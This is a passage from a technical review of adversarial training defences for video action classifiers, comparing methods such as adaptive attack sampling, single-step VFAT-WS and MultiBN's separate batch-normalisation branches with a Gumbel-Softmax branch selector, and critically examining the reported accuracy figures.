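The MSD model does well under PGD and SPA but labels only 1.7% of videos correctly under ROA, much like a model trained on PGD alone. This is probably because Maini and colleagues defined MSD's steps and projections for L-infinity, L2 and L1, so every perturbation it produces stays within one of those three budgets.

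An ROA rectangle far exceeds these budgets. Its largest change to a colour value is about 64 times the L-infinity limit, and its changes in a single frame can reach an L1 norm of 2,700 and an L2 norm of about 52. Maini and colleagues' budgets for CIFAR10 images were 12 for L1 and 0.5 for L2. Video frames have about 12 times as many pixels as those images, which is far too few to account for the difference. Training within such budgets never includes an opaque rectangle. Lo and Patel found the same weakness on photographs, where MSD kept 52.7% accuracy under PGD and 6.7% under ROA, so the failure has little to do with video.

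If ROA were added to MSD as a fourth kind of step, the steps would undo each other. Projecting faint noise over the whole frame onto the rectangle would erase everything outside it. A later step that went back to the L-infinity budget would cut a change of 200/255 inside the rectangle to 4/255. Norm budgets overlap enough for the search to move between them, whereas PGD and ROA share only faint changes inside one rectangle. Tramèr and Boneh had already warned that efficient searches over several attack types may be hard when the sets of allowed perturbations hardly overlap. AVG and MAX avoid the problem by running each attack separately, but this takes more computation.

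### Drawing one attack at a time

Kinfu and Vidal reduce that price by using only one attack per batch and choosing it at random. If all attacks were equally likely, the network might end up strong against some and weak against others. Adaptive sampling therefore sets the probability of each attack in proportion to its current loss:

$$P(i) = \frac{\sum_{n} L(F(X_n+\delta_n^{i};\theta),\,y_n)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{n} L(F(X_n+\delta_n^{j};\theta),\,y_n)}$$

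Here n indexes the training batches, and δ<sub>n</sub><sup>i</sup> is attack i on batch n. If four attacks have losses of 3, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, their probabilities are 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. The second attack is still used on one batch in eight on average, whereas MAX leaves out any attack that never has the highest loss.

The scheme also has a weakness. A high loss on an attack may mean that the network needs more training against it, or that no amount of training will help. In the second case, the scheme keeps assigning a large share of the batches to that attack, which leaves fewer for the others.

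Updating the probabilities requires running every attack on the training data, so Kinfu and Vidal do it only every ten epochs (passes through the training set). With six non-zero budgets, these updates add roughly 60% to the work of generating attacks, whereas AVG would multiply that work by six.

The attacks in the formula can differ in type or only in budget. In their first experiment, Kinfu and Vidal varied only the budget of full-frame PGD, from 0 to 12 in steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They compared adaptive sampling with curriculum training, which raises the budget from 0 to 12 during training, and with the reverse schedule, which lowers it. The table gives accuracy on UCF-101 in per cent. The test attacks used a tuned step size.

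| Training budget | Clean | Test budget 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Fixed at 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Adaptive sampling, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

A network trained at a fixed budget of 12 does much worse than one trained at 8 on clean videos and at test budgets of 4 and 8, and it does no better even at a test budget of 12. Kinfu and Vidal found a similar pattern when they compared step sizes.

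They conclude that training should use less than optimal attacks. The curriculum complicates this conclusion. It ends on the same budget of 12, yet it produces the most robust model in the table at every test budget, and its clean accuracy is only three points below that of the model trained at 8. Both models that started at 12 did badly, so strong attacks may do most of their harm early, before the network has learned to recognise the actions under milder ones. The falling schedule also finishes on nearly clean videos, so the network may instead have forgotten its earlier training. Even with the rising schedule, the gap between training and validation accuracy kept growing as the budget went up.

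### Adaptive sampling over attack types

In their second experiment, Kinfu and Vidal sample from four attack types during training instead of from several budgets. The four are the single-step and iterative versions of the frame saliency attack, masked PGD (which closely resembles ROA), and an attack on the border. They did not train on a fifth type, the flickering attack. Each result below for an attack is the average over three settings of that attack.

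| Test | No defence | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| Frame saliency, single step | 0.0 | 74.4 |
| Frame saliency, iterative | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| Masked PGD | 7.0 | 67.5 |
| Border | 0.0 | 80.2 |

These results appear far better than anything AVG or MAX achieved, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the test used only 100 videos, so each accuracy figure under attack is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way. Kinfu and Vidal don't report union accuracy here, but it can't exceed the 67.5% for masked PGD.

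The choice of attacks matters more, because neither the training mix nor the test includes full-frame PGD with many steps. The experiment therefore leaves out the pairing on which AVG did worst, faint noise over the whole video together with an opaque region. The model in the budget experiment did face full-frame PGD, and its clean accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 92.6% for the model here. The two models were trained with the same method on different mixes of attacks, so the 92.6% clean accuracy and the budget experiment's PGD results come from different defences.

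### Perturbations that mix two types

AVG, MAX and adaptive sampling all assume that an attacker uses one type per clip. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes two, spending a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. For additive perturbations r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> and a linear classifier with weights w, mixing gains nothing, because

$$w\cdot(\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2) = \beta\,(w\cdot r_1) + (1-\beta)\,(w\cdot r_2)$$

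and a weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two parts. Neural networks behave roughly linearly close to the original image, and the measurements fit. On CIFAR10, a MAX-trained model fell only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker could mix L-infinity and L1 noise.

The argument does not hold for spatial changes, which move pixels instead of adding to them. Tramèr and Boneh trained another model on L-infinity noise and on small rotations and shifts. It kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of the two, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. On MNIST, the figures were 83.8% and 62.6%. Training on each type separately therefore leaves a model more vulnerable to attacks that combine them.

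DeepSAVA attacks a video by adding noise and spatial distortion to a single frame. It alternates between searching for the most influential frame with Bayesian optimisation and computing the noise and distortion for that frame together with gradient descent. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past trials to decide what to try next. Mu and colleagues used the resulting clips for adversarial training and report that this produced more robust video classifiers than training on PGD attacks.

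PGD training is a weak baseline for spatial attacks. The accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR10 model, trained only on L-infinity noise, fell to 8.7% once the attacker could also choose rotations and shifts, so a model trained on distortions should easily beat one that wasn't. The comparison doesn't show whether training on one altered frame helps against noise on every frame or a rectangle covering part of every frame. The frame search also adds computation for each training clip.

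Mu and Ruan's published code for *DeepSAVA* covers three classifiers: I3D, Inception-v3, which works on single images, and a recurrent network that takes in image features frame by frame. For the recurrent model, the code first trains Inception-v3 adversarially, then trains the recurrent part on the features Inception-v3 extracts. Most of that model's protection presumably comes from Inception-v3, which doesn't use the order of the frames.

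### Training with a single attack step

The simplest way to shorten adversarial training is to replace the five or more PGD steps with one. This risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the perturbations that a single step produces but abruptly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VFAT-WS, a single-step method for video that tries to prevent this by varying the fine detail of the training clips.

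The method starts from the observation that adversarial noise sits mostly in high frequencies, meaning fine texture and sharp edges, while the content of a scene is mostly in the low frequencies. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A Gaussian blur separates each clip into a smooth part and the fine detail that the blur removes.
2. The weak version of the clip gets its fine detail back from the wrong time, shifted by several frames. In the strong version, the blur and the shift are larger, and the detail is also mixed with detail from other videos.
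3. A single PGD step from a random starting point attacks each version.
4. The network trains to label the weak version correctly, with and without the attack, and to give both attacked versions nearly the same class probabilities as the unattacked weak one.

The last part is the weak-to-strong consistency. The full loss is

$$L = \lambda\,(L_{weak} + \mu L_{strong}) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{CE}$$

where L<sub>CE</sub> is the usual classification loss, and L<sub>weak</sub> and L<sub>strong</sub> measure how far the outputs on the two attacked versions are from the output on the unattacked weak one. Wang and colleagues set both λ and μ to 0.8, which gives the classification loss a weight of only 0.2. Because the fine detail no longer goes reliably with the label, the network has less reason to use it, and one attack step can't produce the same easily learned pattern every time.

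A simpler variant, VFAT-S, uses only the strong version. Wang and colleagues compared both with PGD training, Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive method, and OUDefend, which adds a network that restores the video. The table gives results for a 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no manual tuning, was run with a budget of 16/255.

| Training method | Minutes | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Average over nine attacks (%) |
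|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 102 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 32.6 |
| OUDefend | 229 | 42.4 | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| Adaptive | 130 | 41.1 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| VFAT-S | 24 | 45.3 | 28.6 | 35.8 |
| VFAT-WS | 40 | 44.5 | 31.3 | 36.6 |

VFAT-WS speeds up training, but the speedup over ordinary PGD training is smaller than the paper's headline figure of nearly 490%, which compares VFAT-WS with OUDefend, the slowest method. VFAT-WS is about two and a half times as fast as PGD training, and about three times as fast on a Video Swin Transformer, where it takes 115 minutes instead of 372. The timings also match the number of forward-backward passes. VFAT-S needs three pairs of passes (one for the attack and two for training) and VFAT-WS needs five (two and three), the same ratio as their training times of 24 and 40 minutes.

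The evidence on catastrophic overfitting is less direct. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, during training. It dropped sharply with plain single-step training and much less with VFAT-WS. But a network with catastrophic overfitting often stays accurate under single-step attacks, so a multi-step attack is the better test. Under AutoAttack, plain single-step training ended at about 20% accuracy, so it hadn't collapsed. The weak augmentation raised accuracy to about 27%, and the full method raised it to about 32%.

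The nine attacks in the last column are ROA, SPA, AF, another border attack, masked PGD, the two frame saliency attacks, the sparse attack that concentrates on a few frames, and a transfer attack that shifts videos in time. VFAT-WS trains only on single-step, full-frame PGD, so its protection against these nine has to come from transfer and from the augmented clips. Several of the nine are closely related, so the list is less varied than it looks. Wang and colleagues also report average accuracy instead of union accuracy.

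A more serious problem with these tests is that several of Wang and colleagues' results show higher accuracy under attack than on clean videos. A properly executed attack can't raise accuracy on the same videos, because leaving a clip unchanged is always within the attacker's budget. On HMDB-51, a PGD-trained 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 has 15.4% accuracy on clean videos and 27.3% under a PGD attack with a budget of 10/255. On UCF-101, OUDefend with the Swin Transformer scores 39.1% on clean videos and 51.5% under ROA. Either the attacks were too weak or the clean and attacked tests weren't comparable.

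The ROA results suggest the same thing. Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18 kept 35.4% accuracy under ROA, while Lo and Patel's PGD-trained network kept only 5.0%, even though its clean accuracy was 78.6%. VFAT-WS's apparent resistance to nine unseen attack types depends on this, though its speed does not.

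## Separate batch normalisation for each kind of input

Joint training sends clean clips and clips under every attack type through the same weights, which may explain much of AVG's loss of clean accuracy. Lo and Patel's video defence, MultiBN, instead shares nearly all of the network but gives each kind of input its own batch normalisation layer. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers still disagree about why it works.

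### How batch normalisation works

A convolutional layer outputs many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position and in each frame. Batch normalisation puts the activations of each channel on a common scale. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, write it as

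$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\xi}} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch, including all frames and positions for video. The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the channel a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scale γ and shift β, together called the affine parameters, then adjust its spread and centre to suit the next layer. Training adjusts γ and β like any other weights, whereas μ and σ² are computed directly from the data.

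At test time a clip may arrive alone, and its label shouldn't depend on which other clips happen to be in its batch. The layer therefore uses a stored mean and variance, which it builds up during training as running averages:

$$\hat{\mu}_{new} = (1-\kappa)\,\hat{\mu}_{old} + \kappa\,\mu$$

With κ = 0.1, a stored mean of 2 and a batch mean of 3 give a new stored mean of 2.1. In ordinary training, the batch and stored values end up nearly equal, but adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that the batch variance of some channels still differed from the stored one near the end of training. Using the stored values for the last ten epochs raised accuracy under attack by 3 points.

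### One set of statistics for two kinds of input

Suppose, as an invented example, that the clean activations in a channel have a mean of 0 and the attacked ones a mean of 4, both with a variance of 1. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5, which match neither group. The batch variance is the variance within each group, 1, plus the squared distance from each group's mean to the batch mean, 4.

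After normalisation with these values, the clean activations have a mean of −0.89 and the attacked ones a mean of +0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1. A single scale and shift can't align the two groups, because it applies the same change to both. With separate statistics, both groups would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the next convolution could treat them alike.

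Xie and Yuille suggested that something similar happens in adversarial training. Under their two-domain hypothesis, clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, and statistics computed on the mixture fit neither. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack was PGD with a budget of 16/255, and the tests used 2,000 steps.

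A network trained only on attacked images reached 39.2% accuracy under attack. Adding the clean versions of the same images to its training lowered this to 20.9%. Giving clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation layers raised it back to 38.3% when the network used the layers for attacked images. When it used the layers for clean images, the same network labelled 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than an ordinarily trained one (78.9%). Group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, gave 39.0% under attack without separate layers.

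These results fit the hypothesis well. Xie and Yuille also plotted the stored means and variances of 20 channels, and the clean and adversarial layers had clearly different values. But mixing did not cause this harm at a budget of 8/255, which they attributed to a smaller gap between the two distributions.

### From an auxiliary layer to MultiBN

The related method AdvProp, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), uses the same separation to raise accuracy on clean images. It adds adversarial images to the training data and passes them through an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers, while clean images use the original set. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), AdvProp also computes the attack through the auxiliary layers. Because AdvProp targets clean accuracy, it can use the original layers for every test image and doesn't need to detect attacks.

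Liu and colleagues extended the idea to several attack types. Their gated batch normalisation has four branches, one for clean images and one each for L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and a small network at each layer estimates how much weight to give each branch. On CIFAR10, this kept 48.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each image, compared with 37.9% for MSD and 28.2% for AVG. A version with only two branches, one for clean images and one for all three attack types, reached 20.7%. This is some evidence for separating the attack types from each other as well as from clean images, although the gate's errors may also have contributed.

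Their theoretical support is weaker. They prove that for a linear classifier the distributions of different attack types are a positive distance apart, but this is true of any two distributions that aren't identical. They don't show that the distance is large enough to matter.

MultiBN has three branches in every batch normalisation layer of a 3D convolutional network: one for clean videos, one for Lp-bounded attacks and one for physically realisable attacks. PGD and ROA represent the two groups of attacks in training, so N = 2 in the objective:

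$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[L(F(X;\theta^{c},\theta^{b}_{0}),y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i\in S_i} L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta^{c},\theta^{b}_{i}),y)\right]$$

Here θ<sup>c</sup> stands for the convolution weights, which all inputs share, and θ<sub>i</sub><sup>b</sup> for the parameters of branch i. Branch 0 is the clean one. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The clean clips pass through the clean branch.
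2. PGD computes its perturbation through the Lp-bounded branch, and the attacked clips then pass through that branch.
3. ROA does the same with the physically realisable branch.
4. The three losses are added. Each branch learns only from its own loss, while the convolution weights learn from all three.

If all the branches were identical, MultiBN would be the version of AVG that Lo and Patel tested. It therefore needs as much computation to generate attacks as that version does, but a few of its parameters don't have to suit every input.

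### Results with hand-picked branches

To test the branches on their own, Lo and Patel first chose the right branch by hand for each kind of input. They sent clips attacked with AF to the physically realisable branch and clips attacked with SPA to the Lp-bounded one, although neither attack appeared in training. The attacker computed each perturbation through the same branch that later classified the clip.

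The table compares the method with three separate networks, trained on clean videos, PGD and ROA respectively, assuming the right network is always chosen for each input. Figures are accuracy on UCF-101 in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | ROA | AF | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 89.0 | 49.0 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| MultiBN, hand-picked branch | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 |

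Sharing the convolution weights lowers accuracy by between two and seven points on four of the inputs and raises it by three on AF. MultiBN's union accuracy is 40.7%, more than twice AVG's 17.3%. It is also close to MultiBN's 46.4% under PGD alone, so most videos classified correctly under PGD are classified correctly under everything else too. If failures under the different attacks were unrelated, the union accuracy would be about 9%, so some videos are evidently hard to classify under every attack and others easy.

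The 40.7% figure assumes that the attack type is known. AVG doesn't need this information, so the comparison overstates how well the branches would work in practice. A working system needs a branch selector, which can make mistakes and which an attacker can target.

Lo and Patel also sent every kind of input through every branch, again computing the attack on the branch under test:

| Branch | Clean | PGD | ROA | AF | SPA |
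|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Lp-bounded | 79.0 | 46.4 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 60.4 |
| Physically realisable | 83.0 | 23.5 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 26.6 |

Each attack branch behaves much like a network trained on that attack alone. The Lp-bounded branch is within seven points of the PGD-trained network on every input and, like that network, has almost no robustness to rectangles and borders. So changing a few parameters per channel is enough to switch a network between two different kinds of robustness.

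The clean branch contributes surprisingly little, since sending clean videos through the physically realisable branch instead would lower accuracy on them by 0.7 points. A defender could use that branch for every input, without a selector. Its average accuracy over the five inputs is 51.1%, compared with 45.3% for AVG, and its clean accuracy is 14 points higher than AVG's. However, its union accuracy could not exceed 23.5%, which is its accuracy against PGD. Separating the two groups of attacks matters most here, whereas the image research had concentrated on separating clean from attacked inputs.

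### Attacks computed on the wrong branch

An attacker may not know which branch will classify a clip, so Lo and Patel computed every attack on each of the three branches and tested it on all three. In the table below, the second column gives the branch that classifies the clip, and the last three columns give accuracy in per cent for attacks computed on each branch.

| Attack | Classified by | Computed on clean | Computed on Lp-bounded | Computed on physically realisable |
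|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Clean | 21.3 | 50.9 | 35.9 |
| PGD | Lp-bounded | 72.6 | 46.4 | 70.5 |
| PGD | Physically realisable | 46.4 | 52.3 | 23.5 |
| ROA | Clean | 13.5 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| ROA | Lp-bounded | 30.4 | 7.7 | 48.2 |
| ROA | Physically realisable | 78.5 | 76.4 | 65.6 |
| AF | Clean | 5.9 | 7.3 | 49.0 |
| AF | Lp-bounded | 16.4 | 1.9 | 33.5 |
| AF | Physically realisable | 75.2 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
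| SPA | Clean | 23.8 | 55.7 | 41.8 |
| SPA | Lp-bounded | 77.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| SPA | Physically realisable | 49.8 | 57.4 | 26.6 |

In all twelve rows, the attack does the most damage, sometimes by a large margin, when the attacker computes it on the same branch that classifies the clip. For example, PGD computed on the clean branch reduces the Lp-bounded branch's accuracy only to 72.6%, about six points below its accuracy on clean videos.

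This happens even though the branches share every convolution, because each branch's scales and statistics determine how much weight it gives each channel. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises two channels equally, and that the loss rises with the first channel and falls with the second. If one branch multiplies the first channel by 2 and the second by 1, the loss rises by 2 − 1 = 1. If another branch multiplies them by 1 and 2, the loss changes by 1 − 2 = −1. PGD therefore brightens the pixel to attack the first branch, but the same change lowers the second branch's loss. Many such differences can add up across a hundred layers.

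The protection is uneven, though. AF computed on the Lp-bounded branch lowers the clean branch's accuracy to 7.3%, close to the 5.9% when AF is computed on the clean branch itself. Neither branch learned to resist opaque regions, so a border that fools one usually fools the other.

The PGD results also include an odd exception. When the attacker computes PGD on the Lp-bounded branch, that branch does slightly worse than the other two, even though it is nominally the correct one. Lo and Patel treat the crossed cases as evidence of security in a grey-box setting. But an attacker who didn't know the branch could average the gradients from all three, and the comparison doesn't include such an attack.

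### The cost in parameters

Adding branches takes very little memory. An ordinary 3 × 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 27 × 64 × 64 = 110,592 weights. A batch normalisation branch for its output stores a scale, a shift, a mean and a variance for each of the 64 channels, or 256 numbers in all. Two extra branches therefore add 512 numbers, less than half a per cent of the convolution's weights, whereas two extra networks would add two more copies of the whole layer.

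Lo and Patel compared MultiBN with an ensemble that has a separate network for each attack type and uses the same selector. The ensemble's size grows in proportion to the number of types, while MultiBN's hardly changes. The selector is a complete 3D ResNet-18, so it adds far more parameters than the branches do, but both systems need it. MultiBN mainly saves memory, because an ensemble that runs only the selected network would take about the same time to classify a clip.

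### Statistics or affine parameters

A separate branch has its own statistics and its own affine parameters, and Xie and Yuille credited the statistics. Algebra already gives some reason for doubt, because separate affine parameters can undo the effect of shared statistics. Leaving out ξ, for any branch k,

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k \;=\; \gamma'_k\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta'_k, \qquad \gamma'_k=\gamma_k\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_k}, \quad \beta'_k=\beta_k+\gamma_k\frac{\mu-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

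In the invented example, the mixture had a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. A scale of √5 for both groups, with a shift of +2 for clean activations and −2 for attacked ones, gives each group a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Separate statistics can't replace a separate scale and shift in the same way, because with a shared scale and shift both groups always come out with the same mean and variance, even if the network would do better with different ones.

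Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. With everything shared, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero by the end of training. With shared statistics but separate scales and shifts, accuracy under attack was more than 34%, matching the fully separate version.

They also trained networks with group normalisation and layer normalisation, neither of which uses batch statistics. These networks too lost their robustness when clean and attacked images shared all parameters, and regained it when each kind of image had its own scales and shifts. This suggests that mixed batch statistics were not the cause.

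This contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille measured with group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own attack, which could produce any wrong label. That is easier than producing one randomly chosen wrong label, as Xie and Yuille's attack had to do. The explanation is plausible, and it may also account for Xie and Yuille's finding that mixing is harmless at small budgets.

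*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated each component in turn, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, for the adversarial branch where there are two.

| Separate for clean and attacked images | Clean, budget 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, budget 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
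| Nothing | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Statistics and affine parameters | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |
| Affine parameters only | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Statistics only | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |

Separate affine parameters alone do about as well as full separation at both budgets. Zhang and colleagues say their results refute the earlier claims about statistics, which is a little strong, because at 8/255 separate statistics alone raise accuracy from 7.0% to 43.0%, most of the way to 46.2%. They fall well short only at the larger budget.

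The top row also shows that testing with PGD alone can be misleading. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, the fully shared network had 49.8% accuracy, about the same as the others, and its weakness appeared only under AutoAttack. Lo and Patel used five PGD steps on video, so they might have missed a similar failure in AVG or MultiBN.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the plot that had supported the two-domain hypothesis. Xie and Yuille's plot compared clean images that had passed through the clean branch with attacked images that had passed through the adversarial branch. The activations that reach a layer depend on the affine parameters of earlier layers, so part of the gap between the two sets of statistics came from the branches' different parameters. When both kinds of image passed through the same affine parameters, their statistics were nearly equal. On an ordinarily trained network,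 random noise shifted the statistics about as much as an attack of the same size, but the noise left accuracy at 86.6% while the attack reduced it to zero.

They propose instead that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks that compete for the same weights, so reserving any parameters for one task should help. Separate final classification layers did help, reaching 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, but they helped less than separate normalisation. Sharing all parameters and adding a loss that pulls the clean and attacked outputs together also helped. That network reached 68.9% on clean images and 23.6% under AutoAttack, better than two branches on both, and it needs no selector. But TRADES uses a similar loss and kept only 5.7% accuracy under ROA on video, so this remedy doesn't obviously extend to several attack types.

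It is still unclear whether MultiBN helps because it separates the statistics or because it separates the affine parameters. The critics' experiments used faint noise, which barely changes the statistics. An opaque rectangle with extreme colours may change them much more, so mixing PGD and ROA inputs could be a real problem even if mixing clean and PGD inputs isn't. Lo and Patel give each kind of input both its own statistics and its own affine parameters, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from their results. Training MultiBN once with shared statistics and once with shared affine parameters would help distinguish them.

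### Doing without batch normalisation or without a choice

If batch normalisation causes the trouble, another remedy is to remove it. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called NoFrost, which keeps training stable by standardising each layer's weights instead of its activations. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, NoFrost reached 74.1% accuracy on clean images and 23.6% under PGD, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for adversarial training with ordinary batch normalisation.

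The gain looks like strong support for the mixture hypothesis, but it may have other causes, because removing the layers also changes the architecture and how it trains. Rebuffi and colleagues report that removing the layers weakens robustness to stronger attacks. Their results with layer and group normalisation also suggest that removing batch statistics isn't enough.

NoFrost is appealing in practice because it has no branch to choose at test time. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) gets the same advantage while keeping batch normalisation. It uses separate layers for clean and adversarial images in training, then classifies every test image with the adversarial set. The paper still gives the mixture of distributions as its reason, even though it was published after the first results against that hypothesis.

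### Transformers

Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance over the features of each token separately. It works the same way in training and testing and stores no averages, so there are no batch statistics to separate. Its learned scale and shift can still differ between kinds of input.

Rebuffi and colleagues tried this on ViT-B16, an image transformer with 86 million parameters, again on ImageNet at 4/255. They also tried an even smaller change, using separate classification tokens. A classification token is a learned vector that enters the network alongside the image tokens and exchanges information with them through self-attention. For networks with two modes, the table shows clean accuracy in the clean mode and robust accuracy in the robust mode.

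| Training | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 0 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Clean and attacked, all shared | 0 | 82.4 | 0 |
| Separate scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.6 | 50.0 |
| Separate classification tokens | 768 | 83.6 | 49.9 |

A transformer that shares everything between clean and attacked images loses all its robustness, although it has no batch statistics to mix. Replacing 768 numbers restores most of that robustness, which fits the two-task explanation better than the mixture hypothesis. The robust mode is still about six points below a network trained only on attacked images. Giving the attacked images slightly more weight in the loss narrowed the gap to four points.

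The tokens also offer a way around choosing a mode. Rebuffi and colleagues mix them into a single token,

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{clean} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{adv}$$

where β is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Moving it gradually trades clean accuracy for robustness, at the cost of running one network. The same mixing failed when they tried it on two networks trained independently. Averaging the outputs of the two modes gave a somewhat better trade-off but doubled the computation.

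A video transformer could have a third token, or a third set of scales and shifts, for physically realisable attacks, but none of these experiments tested this. Rebuffi and colleagues worked on still images and gave each network only two modes, clean and attacked. Lo and Patel tested their three branches on video, but only in 3D convolutional networks.

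## Selecting the normalisation branch at test time

MultiBN's union accuracy of 40.7% depended on someone choosing the right branch for every clip. To automate this choice, Lo and Patel add a branch selector, a second network that estimates each clip's input type and weights the branches accordingly.

### From a clip to three weights

The selector is a lightweight 3D ResNet that receives the same clip as the main network. It outputs a probability for each of three classes (clean, Lp-bounded and physically realisable) instead of the main network's 101.

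The 2020 preprint of the paper used only the branch with the highest probability and ignored the other two. Lo and Patel trained a separate detector on 11,199 clips, consisting of clean, PGD and ROA versions of 3,733 training videos, and a switch sent each clip to one branch. A hard switch like this prevents the selector and the classifier from being trained together. A small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change which branch is chosen, so the gradient through the switch is zero almost everywhere, and training can't use the classifier's errors to correct the selector.

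The final version replaces the switch with the Gumbel-Softmax function, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) proposed as a smooth approximation to drawing one option at random:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\exp\left((\log \pi_j + G_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the selector's probability for branch i, and ρ<sub>i</sub> is the weight the branch receives. The G<sub>i</sub> are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Their shape is chosen so that log π<sub>i</sub> + G<sub>i</sub> is largest for branch i with probability exactly π<sub>i</sub>. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread over the branches. (Lo and Patel call the π<sub>i</sub> logits, which are raw scores and may be negative. Since the formula takes their logarithms, they have to be probabilities.)

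In every batch normalisation layer, all three branches process the clip, and the layer passes on the weighted sum of their outputs h<sub>i</sub>:

$$\tilde{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\rho_i\,h_i$$

At test time, each branch only multiplies a channel by one stored number and adds another, so h<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>x + b<sub>i</sub>. The sum is then

$$\tilde{h} = \Big(\sum_i \rho_i a_i\Big)x + \sum_i \rho_i b_i$$

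which is what a single branch with averaged parameters would compute. A blend therefore costs almost nothing extra to run. It also means that the selector doesn't really choose between three networks. It sets the network to some point between them, and each of the three branches is only a corner of that range.

### How hard the choice is

For a given clip, the selector might assign a probability of 0.80 to clean, 0.15 to Lp-bounded and 0.05 to physically realisable. Without the noise, the formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

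| Temperature | Clean branch | Lp-bounded branch | Physically realisable branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.99999995 | 0.00000005 | less than 0.000000000001 |

At a temperature of 0.1, this is practically a hard choice. At 1, the weights equal the probabilities, so a fifth of every layer's output comes from branches meant for attacked videos. Lo and Patel set the temperature to 1 and argue that the correct branch will dominate the sum. This is true if the selector gives that branch a probability very close to 1. A probability of 0.999, for example, gives a nearly hard choice at any temperature up to 1. When the probability is spread across branches, each layer blends their outputs.

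In this example, the noise would give another branch the largest weight in 20% of draws. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help, because dividing all the sums by the same number doesn't change which is largest. During training, the noise exposes the classifier to different blends, but at test time it could give the same clip different labels on different runs, so it makes sense to switch it off.

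### Training the selector and the classifier together

Lo and Patel train the whole system on one combined loss. Write D for the selector, θ<sup>d</sup> for its weights, which are also part of θ, and z<sub>i</sub> for the true kind of input, with z<sub>0</sub> meaning clean:

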